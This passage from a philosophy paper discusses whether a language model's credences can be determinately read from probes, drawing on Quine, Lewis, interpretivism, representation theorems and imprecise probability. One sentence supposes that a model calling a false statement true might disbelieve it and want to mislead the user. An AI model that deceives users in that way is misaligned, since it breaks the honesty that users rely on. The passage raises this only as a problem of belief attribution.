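Probes raise Zynda's problem in a new form. Several scalings of the same direction can fit the same steering experiments if the researcher also adjusts the rule that links credences to answers.

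### Interpretation and indeterminacy

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist who is translating an unknown language. A speaker says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached part of a rabbit", because whenever one is present, so is the other. Asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?" doesn't settle it, because the linguist also has to translate the word for "same", and can do so in a way that preserves either translation. Quine concludes that two translation manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, and that there would then be no fact about which was right. He calls this the indeterminacy of translation.

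Lewis asks a similar question about minds in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he is disposed to behave, and asks what Karl believes, what he wants, and what his words mean. Lewis sets out principles that the right answer should satisfy. For example, Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of his behaviour. Under the principle of charity, they should also be roughly what they ought to be, given his life history.

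Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy requirement comes from this tradition, but Lewis's version of charity is different. He would attribute to Karl the errors that we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. If a language model learned a popular misconception from its training text, Lewis's principle implies that we should attribute to it a high credence in that misconception. Under the accuracy requirement, that credence would count against the readout. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but rejected the idea because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should believe after reading much of the internet. Accuracy is easier to test, but it misses some cases that Lewis's principle would handle.

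Smith and colleagues apply indeterminacy to models. They say that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. Even when the system is a person, several belief attributions may predict its behaviour equally well. Someone at the office who says they left their keycard at home might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface, and there may be no deeper fact about which. Smith and colleagues call this a "residual 'indeterminacy of translation'" and stress that it doesn't make beliefs meaningless.

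The problem is worse for language models because an observer usually infers beliefs from actions and desires together, and nobody knows which desires a language model has, if any. An animal's desires are easy to guess, since most concern food, danger, rivals or mates. If a model calls a false statement true, it may believe the statement and want to inform the user, or disbelieve it and want to mislead them. Smith and colleagues add that a model's only actions in plain conversation are its words, so an observer has no other behavior to compare them with. They suggest studying models that act through software tools, whose actions could contradict their words.

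Even a complete record of choices might leave the credence open. Standard representation theorems assume that a prize is worth the same whichever possibility comes true, and Meacham and Weisberg note that people arguably don't value things that way. Suppose a model values a bet that pays only if a statement is true at 60. There are at least two explanations:

| | Credence that the statement is true | Value of the prize if it is | Value of the bet |
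|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0.60 | 100 | 60 |
| Second explanation | 0.80 | 75 | 60 |

The second explanation can match the first on every other option too. It multiplies the credence in "true" by 4/3 and the value of every outcome in that case by 3/4. It halves the credence in "false", from 0.40 to 0.20, and doubles the values there. All expected values stay the same, so no choice can distinguish the two explanations. If training has made a model reluctant to endorse a harmful claim, winning a bet on that claim may be worth less to it. Its choices would then fit a higher credence than the one the standard theorem assigns.

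Interpretivism also weakens the link between credences and activations. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that searches through possible moves and often makes a certain kind of attack. An opponent can predict this even if nothing inside the program represents that kind of attack. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work exactly like this, but in principle the best interpretation of a model's behaviour could assign it a credence of 0.7 even if no layer or direction carries that value. Disagreement between readouts would then be evidence against a single internal representation, but not against a single credence in the interpretivist's sense.

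### Testing the argument for indeterminacy

These ideas suggest an argument that the model's credence is indeterminate:

1. Several readouts meet every criterion for a good readout equally well.
2. Nothing beyond the criteria fixes the model's credence.
3. Therefore, where those readouts differ, there is no fact about which one gives the model's credence.

The best objection to the first premise is that the ties may come from weak tests. Researchers usually apply one or two criteria at a time to a few kinds of statement. Perhaps only one readout would survive if they tested accuracy, coherence, generality and use together on thousands of statements, including conjunctions and subjects absent from training. Lewis was similarly optimistic about people. He wrote that a proof that all the known constraints allowed two perfect solutions would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

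But Lewis was talking about perfect solutions, and he accepted that several imperfect ones might tie. No known readout of a language model is perfect. The criteria can also conflict, and the choice of readout then depends on how they are weighted. Roth and colleagues' reconciliation procedure can force two probes to agree, but it does this by moving them towards the true answers, which may not be the model's. So the first premise plausibly describes current readouts, although nobody has shown that the same ties would remain under better tests.

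A realist will reject the second premise and say that the criteria are evidence of a credence but don't make it what it is. If two thermometers pass every available test and still disagree, it doesn't follow that the room has no temperature. The Holmes case supports the realist, since Holmes's credences change while everything the theorem uses stays the same.

The reply to the comparison with a room's temperature is that physics defines temperature independently of thermometers, whereas no comparable theory specifies which activations constitute a credence. An unknown fact about the brain might settle which credence a person has, but researchers can already inspect every weight and activation in an open language model. They may not understand what they see, but if two readouts are equally good given all of this information, the realist has to name the further fact that favours one of them.

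*Are language models rational?* suggests that the model's history could settle which direction in its activations encodes its credence. In this account, a state is a belief if its function is to be true, and it can acquire that function when training selects it for contributing to truthful answers. Two directions might now do equally well on every test, but perhaps training for truthfulness strengthened only one of them. Researchers could check this by comparing saved versions of the model from before and after that training.

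This is a gap in the second premise, but the model's history may not settle much. Training could strengthen both directions, and, as the paper acknowledges, human raters reward what they believe to be true. History also bears more on which direction represents the belief than on whether a score of 1 means a credence of 0.7 or 0.9. The argument is therefore strong for interpretivists, who already hold that good interpretation is all there is to having a credence. For realists, it shows only that nobody can currently tell which readout is right. Either way, it applies only to statements on which the tied readouts differ, so it gives no reason to doubt that the model has a high credence in the Paris sentence.

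### Differences of scale and differences of order

Some differences between readings are harmless. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is also at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both numbers are correct. The formula F = 1.8C + 32 converts every reading, and the conversion never changes which of two rooms is warmer or whether one difference in temperature is twice another. Zynda's b and p are related in the same way, provided that anyone who uses b also uses its rule for valuing options.

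Rescaling a probe isn't quite as harmless as changing temperature scales. Suppose a probe gives the claims that a town is in France, Belgium or Switzerland credences of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Doubling its scores turns these into 0.50, 0.10 and 0.10, which sum to only 0.70. The town must be in one of the three countries, so the credences should sum to 1. Temperature readings for several rooms don't have to add up to a fixed total.

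Suppose one readout gives a statement 0.60 and another, with doubled scores, gives it 0.69. If both numbers are ordinary probabilities, the first readout ranks the statement as less likely than drawing a winning ticket when 65 of 100 tickets win, and the second ranks it as more likely. Changing the notation can't remove that difference. The difference is conventional only if the two readouts match on all such comparisons once their numbers are translated to a common scale. The rules of probability could select one scale, as in the test with conjunctions. But if the model's states break those rules on every scale, choosing one is partly a convention, and the comparisons with lotteries have no definite answer.

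Converting between scales can't reconcile two readouts that rank statements differently. Suppose one gives 0.4 to "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" and 0.6 to "most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins", while the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. They can't both accurately measure a single precise credence in each statement. At least one may be wrong, they may be reading different states, or the model may have no settled view about which claim is more likely.

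Published results provide little evidence of how common such reversals are. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks true statements against false ones. A set of 100 true and 100 false statements contains 19,900 pairs, of which 10,000 combine a true statement with a false one. Two probes with a perfect AUROC agree on all 10,000, but they could order the other 9,900 pairs, in which both statements are true or both are false, in opposite ways. A direct test would take readouts that pass the same tests and count the pairs they order differently, leaving out pairs whose scores are so close that noise could reverse them.

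### What a range would claim

If good readouts give a statement values of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, a researcher could report a range from 0.30 to 0.70. The range could express the researcher's uncertainty about one precise credence, in which case better methods should narrow it. It could instead describe an imprecise credence in the model, which better methods would not narrow. Or it could just record how much the chosen readouts differ, which is the only claim the readings support by themselves.

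The width of the range depends on which readouts the researcher admits, and a single bad probe with a reading of 0.05 would stretch it considerably. The admission rule, such as accuracy within one point of the best probe on a named set of statements, therefore has to appear with the result. The range isn't a confidence interval, because the readouts aren't a random sample. Nothing justifies saying that the credence has a 95% chance of lying inside the range, or that the middle is more likely than the ends. The range also isn't an estimate of how often statements like this are true, since that depends on the calibration set.

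Lotteries could in principle separate an imprecise credence from a precise one that researchers can't measure well. A model with a precise credence of 0.55 in a statement should prefer a bet on it to a lottery for the same prize with 54 winning tickets out of 100, but should prefer 56 winning tickets to the bet. A model with an imprecise credence from 0.30 to 0.70 should have no preference anywhere between 30 and 70 tickets, and adding one ticket within that range shouldn't give it one. But a model that has to choose will pick an option even without a preference, so the missing preference would show up as choices that vary with the wording or the order of the options. A precise credence with a noisy decision process could look much the same. The test also relies on the model caring about the prize.

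An imprecise credence also gives less guidance. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, considers two bets. The first loses $10 if a statement is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the reverse. The first bet has an expected value of −$2.50 at a credence of 0.70, and the second has the same expected value at a credence of 0.30. Someone whose credence runs from 0.30 to 0.70 might therefore reasonably decline each bet, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Elga concludes that rational credences are precise, while defenders of imprecise credences look for better rules for making a series of choices. A user who acts on a range read from a model also needs such a rule.

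Ranges for single statements also hide how the readings vary together:

| | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Statement B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.80 |

All three readouts give B a probability 0.10 higher than A's. The ranges alone don't show this agreement, and their overlap over most of their length suggests that the readouts don't settle which statement is more probable. An imprecise credence would preserve the agreement because it is a set of probability functions, each covering all the statements. A researcher can also preserve it by publishing each readout's values for every statement alongside the ranges.
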